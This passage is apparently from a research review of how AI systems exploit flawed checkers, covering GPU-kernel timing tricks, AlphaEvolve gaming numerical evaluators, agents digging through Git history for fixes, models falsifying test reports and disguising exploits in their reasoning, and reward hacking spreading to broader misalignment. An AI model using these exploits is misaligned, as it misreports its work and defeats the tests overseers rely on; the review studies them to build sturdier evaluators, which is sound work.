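| Method | Flagged submissions | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision | 259 (6.4%) | Convention: the tolerance |
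| Replacing the timing functions | 134 (3.3%) | Tampering |
| Using a stream the timer does not record | 100 (2.5%) | Convention: which work counts |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 (1.6%) | Convention: repeated runs on the same input |
| Other methods | 29 (0.7%) | Mostly conventions about timing and checking |

By this division, about three quarters of the flagged submissions relied on conventions. Lin and colleagues group the methods differently, putting lower precision in the same category as replacing the timing functions. The division above is more useful for choosing a repair, because changing the inputs, the tolerance or the timing rules can remove a convention exploit, whereas tampering requires protecting the evaluator's own code. Lin and colleagues' checker, for example, confirms that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses. The division does not separate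 honest from dishonest behaviour, because hiding work on a second stream can be as deliberate as replacing the timer.

The 14.5% is a share of all submissions, including intermediate attempts, so it doesn't show how many problems ended with an exploit. The flags came from automatic checks and a language model that read the code, and the paper gives no error rate for them.

Some of the repairs restrict legitimate programs. The checker bans extra streams altogether, which prevents some kernels from using a valid way to run work in parallel.

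Lin and colleagues also calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could complete each task, based on the number of operations and the amount of data to move, and review any kernel that appears to be faster. A similar calculation would have exposed the ReLU exploit. The task involves reading 1.6 billion numbers and writing them back, or moving about 12.9 gigabytes of data. The processor in that test can move at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so a real ReLU needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch would have had to take a full second for the 374-fold speed-up to be genuine. The check can miss small cheats whose run times stay above the limit. It can also flag legitimate shortcuts, such as returning zeros on the three KernelBench tasks, which was correct.

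Stronger models do not always exploit checkers more. Baronio and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model frequently hacked its reward by copying the PyTorch reference or calling it when its own kernel failed. They suggest that hacking tends to appear when a task is too hard for the model. If none of its genuine kernels work, only the hacked ones earn a reward, and training reinforces them strongly. They switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, but on tasks that combined several operations, it rewrote the simple ones and left the computationally intensive one to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any kernel that used PyTorch's built-in operations.

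### Checkers in mathematical search

Searches for mathematical objects raise similar problems, because many conditions must hold at infinitely many points. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly modifies programs that construct or search for an object, such as a function or an arrangement of spheres, and an evaluator scores the result.

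The researchers report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator. One flaw was that the evaluator checked conditions such as positivity only at separate points. For example, (x − 0.55)² − 0.001 is positive at every multiple of 0.1 but negative between about 0.518 and 0.582, so a checker that samples only multiples of 0.1 would accept it as positive everywhere. The hidden poles in symbolic regression escape detection in the same way.

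Numerical integration caused trouble in the first problem the team tried, which was to find a function that overlaps heavily with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator shifted the function by each distance from 0 to 1, multiplied the original by the shifted copy and calculated the area under the product. The score was the smallest of these areas divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411.

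AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always arrived at a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score. Numerical integration estimates an area from a limited number of heights, assuming that the function behaves reasonably between them. The score rises if, for instance, the method underestimates the total area in the score's denominator.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with bounded heights and steps of fixed width. The area under a step function is exactly the sum of the areas of its rectangles. Its overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between multiples of the step width, so the minimum can be found by checking a finite list of shifts. They did not rerun this problem, but step functions had worked well on related ones, where AlphaEvolve improved several known bounds.

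Exact arithmetic fixes another weakness, rounding error. In one problem, the score depended on the last point at which a function changes sign, and rounding can give a value near zero the wrong sign. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. The researchers compared a fast floating-point checker, which they call "leaky", with one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about how densely spheres can fill space, they needed exact fractions and extra digits of precision. Exact checkers are slower, so a search can test fewer candidates in the same time.

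A fast check can guide the search if a stricter one follows. For a problem about polynomials, the team scored candidates at points around a circle, then retested the finished ones at more closely spaced points. The retest reduces the risk of missing a failure between points but does not eliminate it.

A mathematical proof can justify a tolerance. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Its numerical solution could contain overlaps of around 10⁻²⁰, which were small enough for the researchers to prove that an exact arrangement exists. For the problem of spreading points evenly over a sphere, they accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and described the results only as high-precision candidates. They suggest certifying these later with Arb, a library for interval arithmetic.

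AlphaEvolve also built a checker's tolerance into one of its solutions. The problem was to stack blocks as far as possible over the edge of a table. The checker rejected stacks that were within a small tolerance of tipping over, so AlphaEvolve's program moved each block back by twice that tolerance. This dependence on a convention did no harm, since it reduced the overhang only slightly and the formula was otherwise the known optimal one.

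A result can be surprising because the researchers made a mistake, not because the program cheated. On a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the researchers believed was the complete answer, because they had overlooked a consequence of the condition on the roots. The corrected analysis led them to propose two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

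An evaluator can also fail if it relies on figures that the candidate supplies. Suppose a search looks for caching heuristics, the rules that decide which data a computer keeps in fast memory, and each candidate reports how much memory it uses. A candidate that under-reports could keep more data than its limit allows and appear to beat one that reports its use accurately. The evaluator can prevent this by measuring memory use directly.

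## Test runners and tool interfaces used by language-model agents

Software that tests programs has to give a result even when a program produces nothing useful. Lehman and colleagues describe an early case in which an evolved program benefited from the rule for handling such output. Researchers tried GenProg, which repairs faulty code by evolving changes to it, on a sorting program with a bug. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. Counting an empty list as sorted is correct, but the tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

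In a 1997 university class, students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One player, an evolved neural network, learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The forfeit rule is fair if programs crash only because of their own faults, but here one player could make another crash.

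### Default outcomes in the agent loop

Language-model agents learn from test runners that need the same kinds of rules. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop in which such an agent works. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a file reader and a command line. When its response contains a tool call, the surrounding software (the harness) runs the call and adds the output to the conversation. The output may be text, an error message or an exit status, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. The loop ends when the model responds without calling a tool. In training on software repositories, the agent's code is then run against hidden tests, and the agent earns the reward if the code passes.

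The designer of the harness and tests has to decide what several awkward outcomes count as:

| Event | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| A file needed for grading is missing | No mismatch, so full marks | Fail |
| The output is empty | No errors in it, so a pass | Fail, unless the right answer is empty |
| The program exits before the tests finish | Pass, if the exit status reports success | Fail |
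| Time runs out | Leave the attempt out of the score | Fail |
| The grader cannot read the answer | Retry, or leave it out | Fail |
| The grader crashes | Retry, or leave it out | Fail |

In another experiment, GenProg scored candidate programs by how closely their output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to all the candidates. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

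*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair broken online services, uses mostly strict rules. It fails any task with malformed or missing evidence, and an agent's timeout counts as its own result. It retries a task only when the benchmark's infrastructure or the harness failed. It also runs each task with a known solution, which must pass, and with an agent that does nothing, which must fail. The do-nothing run exposes rules that reward inactivity. That run would have missed the empty-list trick, because the original sorting program failed some tests and GenProg had to change the program to get the reward.

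Under strict scoring rules, an agent can fail despite honest work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports 13 trials in which an agent rebuilt a component using a version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that didn't match the grader's. The grader then crashed, and the agent failed the trial. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) instead excludes infrastructure failures from scoring. That is fairer if the agent had no part in the failure, but an agent that can cause failures could exploit the rule. For example, if an agent passes six tasks out of ten and its four failed attempts crash the grader, those attempts drop out of the score and its success rate rises from 60% to 100%.

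### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Every test suite also treats untested behaviour as correct by default. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often this lets a wrong patch pass. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, each with a reference fix written by developers.

A language model acted as the attacker. It was given the issue, the tests that the fix had to pass and, in most runs, the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It then proposed patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran these patches against the official tests. A second program then called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the code's behaviour with that of the reference fix.

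| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaved differently | Tasks where the difference affected a case stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch that differs from the reference only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The last row is closest to training, where an agent would not see the fix. Seeing part of the fix helped the attacker avoid solving the task by accident. When the attacker saw none of it, 31% of the passing patches were the reference fix. The June version lacked a check for this and reported 28.6% instead of 22.4%, because three of its 14 "hackable" tasks passed only with the correct fix. All 49 tasks came from two of the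 benchmark's 12 repositories, so the rates may not hold for the rest.

These figures measure how many wrong patches an attacker can get past the tests. Ordinary agents seem to submit far fewer. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference solution on a case in the issue. A language-model review judged many of these differences harmless and classed 6.9% of the attempts as wrong fixes. One wrong fix handled only the exact path that the test checked. Another was supposed to restore a registry of 589 components but loaded only 400.

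The same approach found wrong fixes in 5.4% of a second training set and 2.3% of a third. On DeepSWE, a more recent benchmark, the attacker could pass the tests with wrong patches on 9 of 112 tasks, but the review confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing submissions from leading models. No person labelled any of these cases, and the audit probably missed some.

Writing better tests is difficult. When a language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of those that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix. In one run, a language-model judge rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

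Rajan's own software had unsafe defaults too. A filter meant to discard bad tests kept tests that it had skipped or that had ended in an error. Another script dropped any part of a patch it could not apply, then tested the rest as if the patch were complete. Rajan now recommends counting a skipped or failed check as a failure and stopping if a patch does not apply in full.

### When false positives affect training

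A wrong program that passes its tests is a false positive, and its effect on training depends on whether the error is random or repeatable. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on coding tasks while randomly flipping test results, with new flips each time a task came up. Zhang (2026) reports in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that flipping up to 15% of the results did little harm to training.

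Let *t* be the chance that a correct program passes and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, correct programs earn *t* − *f* more on average. This difference is Youden's index, *J*, which equals 1 for a perfect verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), another study of random flips, uses *J* = 1 as its noise-free baseline. With 15% of results flipped, *t* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.15, so *J* is still 0.70 and training continues to favour correct programs. But a fixed test suite gives the same program the same result every time. A wrong program that passes therefore always earns 1, the same as a correct one, and more training will not average the error away.

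Zhang tested the repeatable kind in an experiment with its main analyses fixed in advance. Two groups of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same 250 short programming tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds per group. One group earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a different set of about 105 per task. Zhang then used the larger set to score both groups on new tasks.

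Models trained with the larger test set did only 0.20 percentage points better, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75, even though the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. The program was wrong in about 48% of them, and the rest included artefacts of the tests.

The models do not seem to have learned these errors from the reward. False positives were as common in the first training steps as later, and the same wrong outputs appeared in samples from the untrained model. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models, short tasks and 400 steps, and it may not apply to errors that are easier to exploit. Zhang also describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which deliberately added systematic errors sometimes made training collapse. The outcome depended more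 on the pattern of the errors than on their overall rate.

### Answers left in the repository

A convention in Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code, can leave the answer to a task where the agent can find it. Designers usually build a training task by copying a project's repository and resetting it to a point before a bug was fixed. Resetting changes which version is current but does not delete later versions. Git keeps them until a cleanup removes them, and by default the cleanup leaves recent ones in place, which helps programmers recover from mistakes. A designer who assumes that a reset deletes later versions may therefore leave the fix in the repository.

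Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history.

In November 2026, Gui reported a study of what agents do when a repository's history does not contain the answer. It tested eight models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline, on 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Each model tried each task three times. Gui blocked network access and removed every later version from the repositories, so the study measured attempts to find an answer rather than successes.

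Nearly all of the eight models looked for an existing fix. They typically began by working on the problem honestly. When that stalled, they looked for later versions of the code, then searched Git's internal storage, and then the rest of the file system. One model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole repository, so the fix might still be in it. Another remembered that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the patch. Searches were more common on harder tasks. No model searched on two easy tasks, one of which was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice.

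Gui's categories probably count some ordinary work as cheating. The most serious category includes listing the libraries installed on the machine, which a programmer might have good reasons to do. Gui acknowledges this for one task, which involved a build failure and accounted for the only flagged behaviour from Claude Opus 4.8.

Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment cannot confirm that, because it did not compare models trained with and without leaks. They could also have picked up the idea from public discussions of how benchmarks work. Removing the answer did not stop the models from looking for it. In a less isolated system, the same search could reach private files or passwords.

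### Test results from the agent's own container

SWE-bench runs its tests and the agent's patch in the same container, an isolated software environment, and the evaluator accepts the results that come out. Wang and colleagues point out that a patch can therefore change the reported results as well as the program being tested, which the evaluation design does not account for. They confirmed the problem with BenchJack, their automated tool for auditing benchmarks, which obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a task.

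Programmers testing their own code can reasonably trust the test report because they gain nothing by deceiving themselves, but an agent in training is rewarded for the report and can gain by falsifying it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with a test runner that had this weakness. They also checked the submissions with a stricter evaluator that called the required function directly in a separate process, compared the answers itself and treated an early exit as a failure.

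In one set of runs, the prompt told the models how the test runner could go wrong, and the instructions ranged from asking them to exploit it to forbidding them to. All four models learned to pass the weak test runner, while their pass rate under the strict one stayed near zero. Forbidding exploitation delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. The training problems were hard, which fits the suggestion in Baronio and colleagues' work on GPU kernels that hacking appears when a model has few honest successes to learn from.

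In other runs, the models learned about test runners from documents earlier in training, and the prompt did not mention hacking. They still learned to exploit the weakness. The two Qwen models hid or disguised the exploit in their written reasoning in about 30% of cases, and the other two did so in nearly all cases.

The trick could also pass from one agent to another through shared code. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing submissions from a hacking agent as examples for different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then used the trick in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, and GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. Programmers routinely copy test settings from existing code, so a model could repeat the trick without having been rewarded for it.

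### The same task through different tools

An agent can depend on a convention without cheating. An agent trained with only one set of tool names, argument layouts and error messages may do worse on the same task with a different set.

Few studies change the interface and hold the task fixed. The most thorough is *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* by Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), who wrote 2,748 tasks and up to 32 sets of tools that could carry out exactly the same actions. For example, an agent might change a customer's order through a dedicated tool, through one large tool with an argument that selects the action, or by opening a transaction, entering each detail in a separate call and then committing the change.

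Across 11 models, success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the interface. Reordering arguments or removing descriptions made little difference. Merging all the tools in a subject area into one reduced success by a median of 19 percentage points. Interfaces that split an action into several dependent calls were often the hardest, though the newest models did better on them. Even the two closed models' success rates each varied by 32 percentage points across interfaces.

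Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on either the original tools alone or a mixture of seven interfaces:

| Interface | Before training | Trained on original tools | Trained on seven interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| Tool names with a category added | 70% | 77% | 76% |
| All tools in a subject area merged | 36% | 47% | 79% |
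| Actions split into transactions | 28% | 30% | 62% |
| Arguments must be looked up first | 7% | 13% | 75% |

Reinforcement learning on the original tools created no new dependence on them, since the model's performance did not fall on any interface, but it left most of the existing weaknesses in place. Imitation training, in which the model copies successful examples, was more harmful. When those examples used the original tools, the model's success on an interface that grouped tools by category fell from 66% to 40%. Training on several interfaces improved performance on those interfaces and similar ones, but not on interfaces changed in new ways.

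Part of the loss came from how Liu and colleagues usually handled calls that did not match the current interface, which was to reject them and return an error. Some models kept using the original tool names after the tools had been merged, and many of the resulting failures became successes when the researchers instead executed any call whose meaning was clear. Typed arguments can stop an invalid call from running, but they don't teach the model the new name.

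The evidence on names is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that meaningless names seriously hurt only their smallest Qwen2.5 model. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), however, meaningless names cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 58.1% to 31.9%, while swapping the real names between tools cut it to 48.6%. The studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the tools' outputs as well as their names. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on simple map queries and calculations, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Switching results from structured data to tables or plain text did little harm. Empty results hurt both versions, and both adapted worse the longer they had trained.

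In the test closest to a changed default, a tool multiplied a value by 0.5 during training and by 0.1 afterwards, and its description was updated to match. The model trained by imitation was more likely than the one trained by reinforcement learning to keep using the old factor. When the only suitable tool failed completely, the reinforcement-learning model often recognised the failure but invented an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its reward that every task has an answer.

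Adding failures, renamed tools and unsolvable tasks to 30% of the imitation examples reduced these problems. The imitation-trained model had declined almost none of the tasks that a fatal error made impossible, but after the change it declined more than 97% of them.

Coding agents show larger differences, but the comparisons are less controlled. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran models on SWE-bench Verified through four harnesses. Two of the models had trained on examples from OpenHands, a widely used open harness:

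| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| The same model after SWE-Lego training | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| The same model after Nebius training | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to its training harness, because the gap between the best and worst scores widened. Their figures also support a milder reading, that the training usually carried over in part. Outside OpenHands, the four fine-tuned models they tested beat their original versions in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception, the SWE-Lego model on OpenCode, was plainly caused by a convention. OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action.

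The harnesses also differ in how they handle planning and long conversations, and the OpenHands scores of the fine-tuned models came from earlier reports instead of new runs. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the remaining gap came from the tool format.

Some larger models' scores hardly depend on the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open models on 642 tasks in three harnesses. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 barely changed, while a third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness. The harness can still affect token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

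### Whether gaming tests leads to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to game tests may also start to behave badly in situations unrelated to tests. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning brought out test gaming in a model that already knew how testing environments worked. The model sometimes paired misaligned reasoning with a final answer that looked safe. Zhang cites the study as evidence that learning to hack can generalise to broad misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behaviour beyond the original task.

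In a separate test of the effect, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment scores rose clearly at about the point in training when models began to hack, and that runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Some models were trained with an "inoculation prompt", which presented hacking as acceptable in that setting. They still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

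One explanation is that a model learns something general about itself when it breaks a rule to earn reward, but not when it has permission. If so, teaching it beforehand that hacking is acceptable should work as well as stating this in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this with synthetic documents. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but the wider misalignment still occurred. The prompt's wording during hacking seems to matter more than the model's stated beliefs.

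*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. After inoculation, a model could therefore get a low misalignment score in a standard evaluation but still behave badly in a setting that resembles its training.

It is also unclear whether exploiting a convention by accident carries the same risk. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the false-positive experiment looked like honest attempts, without the cheating that seems to drive the wider effect. However, the experiment did not test the models for misalignment.

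## Typed operations that rule out undefined inputs

Protected division needs a default value because it accepts a divisor of zero. A designer can instead use types to exclude zero divisors. A type is a label on a value, such as "whole number", "text" or "3 × 3 matrix". The designer specifies which types each operation accepts and returns. A type checker then rejects any program that gives an operation a value of a type it does not accept, usually before the program runs.

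How many undefined inputs typing rules out depends on how precisely the type labels describe values. Under Koza's rule, pdiv(0, x − 2) acts as an equality test, returning 1 at x = 2 and 0 everywhere else. The table applies five designs to this expression, from weakest to strongest, with x between 1 and 3.

| Design | What division accepts or returns | Does it reject pdiv(0, x − 2)? |
|---|---|---|
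| Separate kinds of value | Accepts any two numbers | No |
| Physical units | Accepts any two quantities and works out the unit of the result | Only if x has a unit |
| Result type | Returns either a number or a failure | Yes, unless the formula handles the failure |
| Refinement type | Accepts only a non-zero divisor | Yes |
| Proof argument | Accepts a divisor only with a proof that it is not zero | Yes |

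### Kinds of value and physical units

Under Koza's closure requirement, every primitive must accept any value that another can produce. *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming* (Montana, 1994) relaxed this requirement. Each primitive in Montana's system has a declared type for every argument and for its result, and the search builds only trees whose types match. Crossover can therefore replace a branch that produces a matrix only with another branch of the same type. To avoid writing a separate addition function for every type, Montana used generic functions, templates whose types the system fills in when it places them in a tree.

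Montana's four test problems needed several types at once. Two involved vectors and matrices: multidimensional least-squares regression and the Kalman filter, which estimates a changing state from noisy measurements. The other two were list operations, one returning the *n*th item and the other applying a function to every item. *Polymorphism and Genetic Programming* later evolved both list operations again with more flexible type variables, and concluded that the added flexibility helped the search.

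Least squares also shows the limits of these types. The best-fitting coefficients are (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb, where A contains the inputs and b the outputs. Types can ensure that the dimensions fit, but a singular matrix, which has no inverse, has the same type as an invertible one. Montana left matrix inversion unprotected and caught the errors when programs ran. These types don't rule out division by zero either. Since 0, x and 2 are all numbers, pdiv(0, x − 2) passes the type check, even though its divisor is zero when x = 2.

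Giving different kinds of value separate types still prevents many mistakes. In a Lean library for quantum physics, Meiburg and colleagues use separate types for the row and column vectors that represent states, so nobody can subtract one from the other by accident. Their type for Hermitian matrices, which represent measurable quantities, allows addition but not ordinary matrix multiplication, because the product of two Hermitian matrices may not be Hermitian.

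Physical units can serve as finer type labels. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud et al., 2026) represents each unit as seven exponents, one for each base unit. Velocity, for example, has an exponent of 1 for metres and −1 for seconds. Multiplication adds the exponents, so velocity times time gives a length. Addition requires both units to be the same, and a sine accepts only a pure number. The system builds each formula from the inputs upwards, so the arguments' units are already fixed when it chooses an operation, and it can exclude invalid operations immediately.

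Constants in this system have no units, so x − 2 is invalid if x is a length. But this unit check doesn't detect whether a divisor can be zero. If y is another length, x/y − 2 is valid, and pdiv(0, x/y − 2) would again be an equality test. The original expression, pdiv(0, x − 2), is also valid if x is a pure number.

Boussif and colleagues also give each operator an explicit domain. Their logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, and a formula that takes the logarithm of anything else has no value at that point, so there is no default to exploit. But the system detects undefined values only when it evaluates the formula on data, so it can still miss a pole between two data points.

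### Results that may be failures

A result type lets division fail without stopping the program. Division returns either a number or a failure marker, and the caller must handle both cases before using the number. The expression 1 + div(0, x − 2) is therefore a type error, because addition requires a number and div might return a failure marker.

The search can get around this if its primitives include one that replaces a failure with a chosen value. If it chooses 1, it recovers Koza's rule exactly. The designer can instead omit that primitive, so that any failure makes the whole formula fail. This works like assigning infinite error to formulas that produce NaN, so it removes the lookup table but not poles between training points.

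Programmers often find result types tiresome. The language Pony offers a division that can fail, but its ordinary integer division returns 0 when the divisor is 0. The Pony tutorial explains that the version that can fail filled code with error-handling blocks, which programmers needed even where they had already checked that the divisor was not 0.

Lean users have the same complaint. In *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, Inoue (2025) asked on the Lean forum why dividing by zero returns a value instead of an error. Kenny Lau showed how to write a division that returns an optional number, then added, "but please don't do it in mathlib". Every later operation, even a less-than comparison, would need a version that accepts optional numbers.

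In return, users could state facts that they cannot express with mathlib's total functions. Lau defined a square root and a division that may have no value, and proved that √(x/(x − 1)) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. Another participant, Yury Kudryashov, suggested building a library of such functions on top of mathlib, with a tool to translate its statements back into ordinary mathlib ones for proof, but said he had no time to build it.

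Meiburg and colleagues extended a result type differently, by adding infinity. Relative entropy measures how distinguishable two quantum states are, and it is infinite for some pairs. A definition in mathlib's usual style would have returned 0 for those pairs. Allowing infinity made the algebra harder, because (x + ∞) − ∞ does not simplify to x. It also exposed an imprecise step in the published proof they were formalising, which subtracted two relative entropies as though both were finite. They say they would have missed this with a finite default.

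### Divisors that must be non-zero

A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type, as in "real number that is not zero". Paulson describes how the proof assistant PVS uses such types. When a user writes a division, even in the statement of a theorem, PVS requires a proof that the divisor is not zero.

For pdiv(0, x − 2), the condition is that x − 2 is never zero. If x lies in [1, 3], the condition fails at x = 2, so no proof exists. If x lies in [3, 5], then x − 2 lies in [1, 3] and the division is safe. In both cases x is a real number, so the checker needs the range of x as well as its basic type. Interval arithmetic can work with that range, or a refinement on x can state it. Some divisors, such as x² + 1, need no range because they are positive for every real x.

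Automatic solvers can prove many of these conditions but not all. Æon, a language designed for evolving programs, uses a solver to check the refinements that the solver can handle before the program runs, and checks the rest at run time. A run-time check covers only the inputs that occur, so a division that passes on every training point may still fail on new data.

In the strictest design, an operation takes a proof that its inputs are valid as an extra argument. Division, for example, takes a numerator, a divisor and a proof that the divisor is not zero. Paulson traces the idea to Nicolaas de Bruijn's AUTOMATH, an early system for checking proofs. De Bruijn soon found that he needed a rule to make all proofs of the same fact interchangeable, because x/y should not depend on how someone proved that y is not zero. Mulligan (2015) writes in *Adventures in Formalization 4* that the proof assistant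 Agda tries to work out the proof automatically, and the user has to supply it only when Agda cannot.

If the language has conditionals, a formula can still test for equality under either of these two designs. The expression "if x − 2 is not zero, then 0/(x − 2), otherwise 1" satisfies both, because it divides only where the divisor is known to be non-zero. It gives exactly the same results as Koza's protected division, but the search now has to construct the exception, which takes extra nodes and is visible to anyone reading the formula. If the primitives include no conditionals, a formula can't test for equality this way.

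### Whether types help or hinder search

Types shrink the space of possible programs, but this does not always make the search easier, because some good programs may be reachable only through invalid ones.

The evidence that typing helps is mixed. *Impact of types on essentially typeless problems in GP* (McPhee, Hopper and Reierson, 1998) compared typed and untyped genetic programming on problems that don't naturally need types. The typed version did significantly better on several problems and about as well on the rest. But types also changed the structure of the programs, and with it the effect of crossover, so the benefit may not have come from excluding invalid programs.

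Using units has clearly improved results on equations from physics. In *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints*, Bruneton (2025) tried to recover 117 known equations exactly from noiseless data. Crossover could swap only branches with the same units.

| Version of the system | Equations recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| No units | 74.2% |
| Units | 85.1% |
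| Units and extra variables built from them | 91.6% |

The extra variables included ratios of quantities with the same unit and sums of squared differences, which give distances. They helped even though they made the search space larger. With units alone, the system never found the law of gravitation in three-dimensional coordinates in five runs. With the extra variables, it found the law in all ten runs. On at least one equation, from the theory of magnetism, the system did worse with units, succeeding in one of five runs compared with three of five without them, though a difference of two runs could be chance.

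Keijzer and Babovic reached a less favourable conclusion about strict unit rules. They compared a strongly typed system, which forbade unit errors, with one that allowed errors but preferred formulas without them. The more permissive system did significantly better on two of four problems and searched more reliably. They found no evidence that the typed system's smaller search space led to better solutions faster, and for scientific discovery the opposite seemed true.

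These results are compatible. Bruneton compared strict unit rules with no unit rules, on equations whose correct form always obeys them. In scientific discovery, the right formula is not known in advance, and the data may omit a quantity the formula needs. For example, the force of a spring is k·x, where the stiffness k is measured in newtons per metre. If the data contain only the force and the extension x, and constants cannot carry units, no formula that obeys the rules can turn metres into newtons. A preference for consistent units, instead of a strict rule, would still let the search find k·x.

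A high rejection rate alone is little evidence that the rules help the search. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) reports that its rules pruned 71.3% of candidates, mostly through unit checks on small expressions. This avoids the computation needed to evaluate them, but it helps only if the search can reach good expressions without going through the pruned ones.

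Fonseca and colleagues proposed genetic programming with refinement types in 2020, and Madeira (2026) tested it on Super Mario levels in *Program Synthesis with Refinement Typed Genetic Programming*. Every candidate was valid with refinements, and none was valid without them. This result covers a single game, and a valid level is not necessarily a good one. Madeira also ran Æon's existing synthesiser, without the new method, on 22 general programming problems. Many of the resulting programs were well typed but crashed or behaved wrongly, especially on problems that involved several types.

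Refinements can also guide a search without excluding any candidates. *Synthesizing Programs from Program Pieces using Genetic Programming and Refinement Type Checking* bases the fitness score on the type check, much as Keijzer and Babovic's more successful system favored correct units without requiring them.

### Why Lean gave up proof-demanding division

Earlier versions of Lean had a division operation that required a proof. According to Meiburg and colleagues, Lean's users came to prefer junk values because of trouble with "dependent rewrites", substitutions in an expression that contains a proof about the thing being replaced.

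Suppose a proof contains div(1, a + b, h), where h is a proof that a + b is not zero. Replacing only a + b with b + a would give div(1, b + a, h), which Lean rejects because h is a proof about a + b. The user has to convert h as well. Ordinary mathlib division has no h, so the substitution takes one step.

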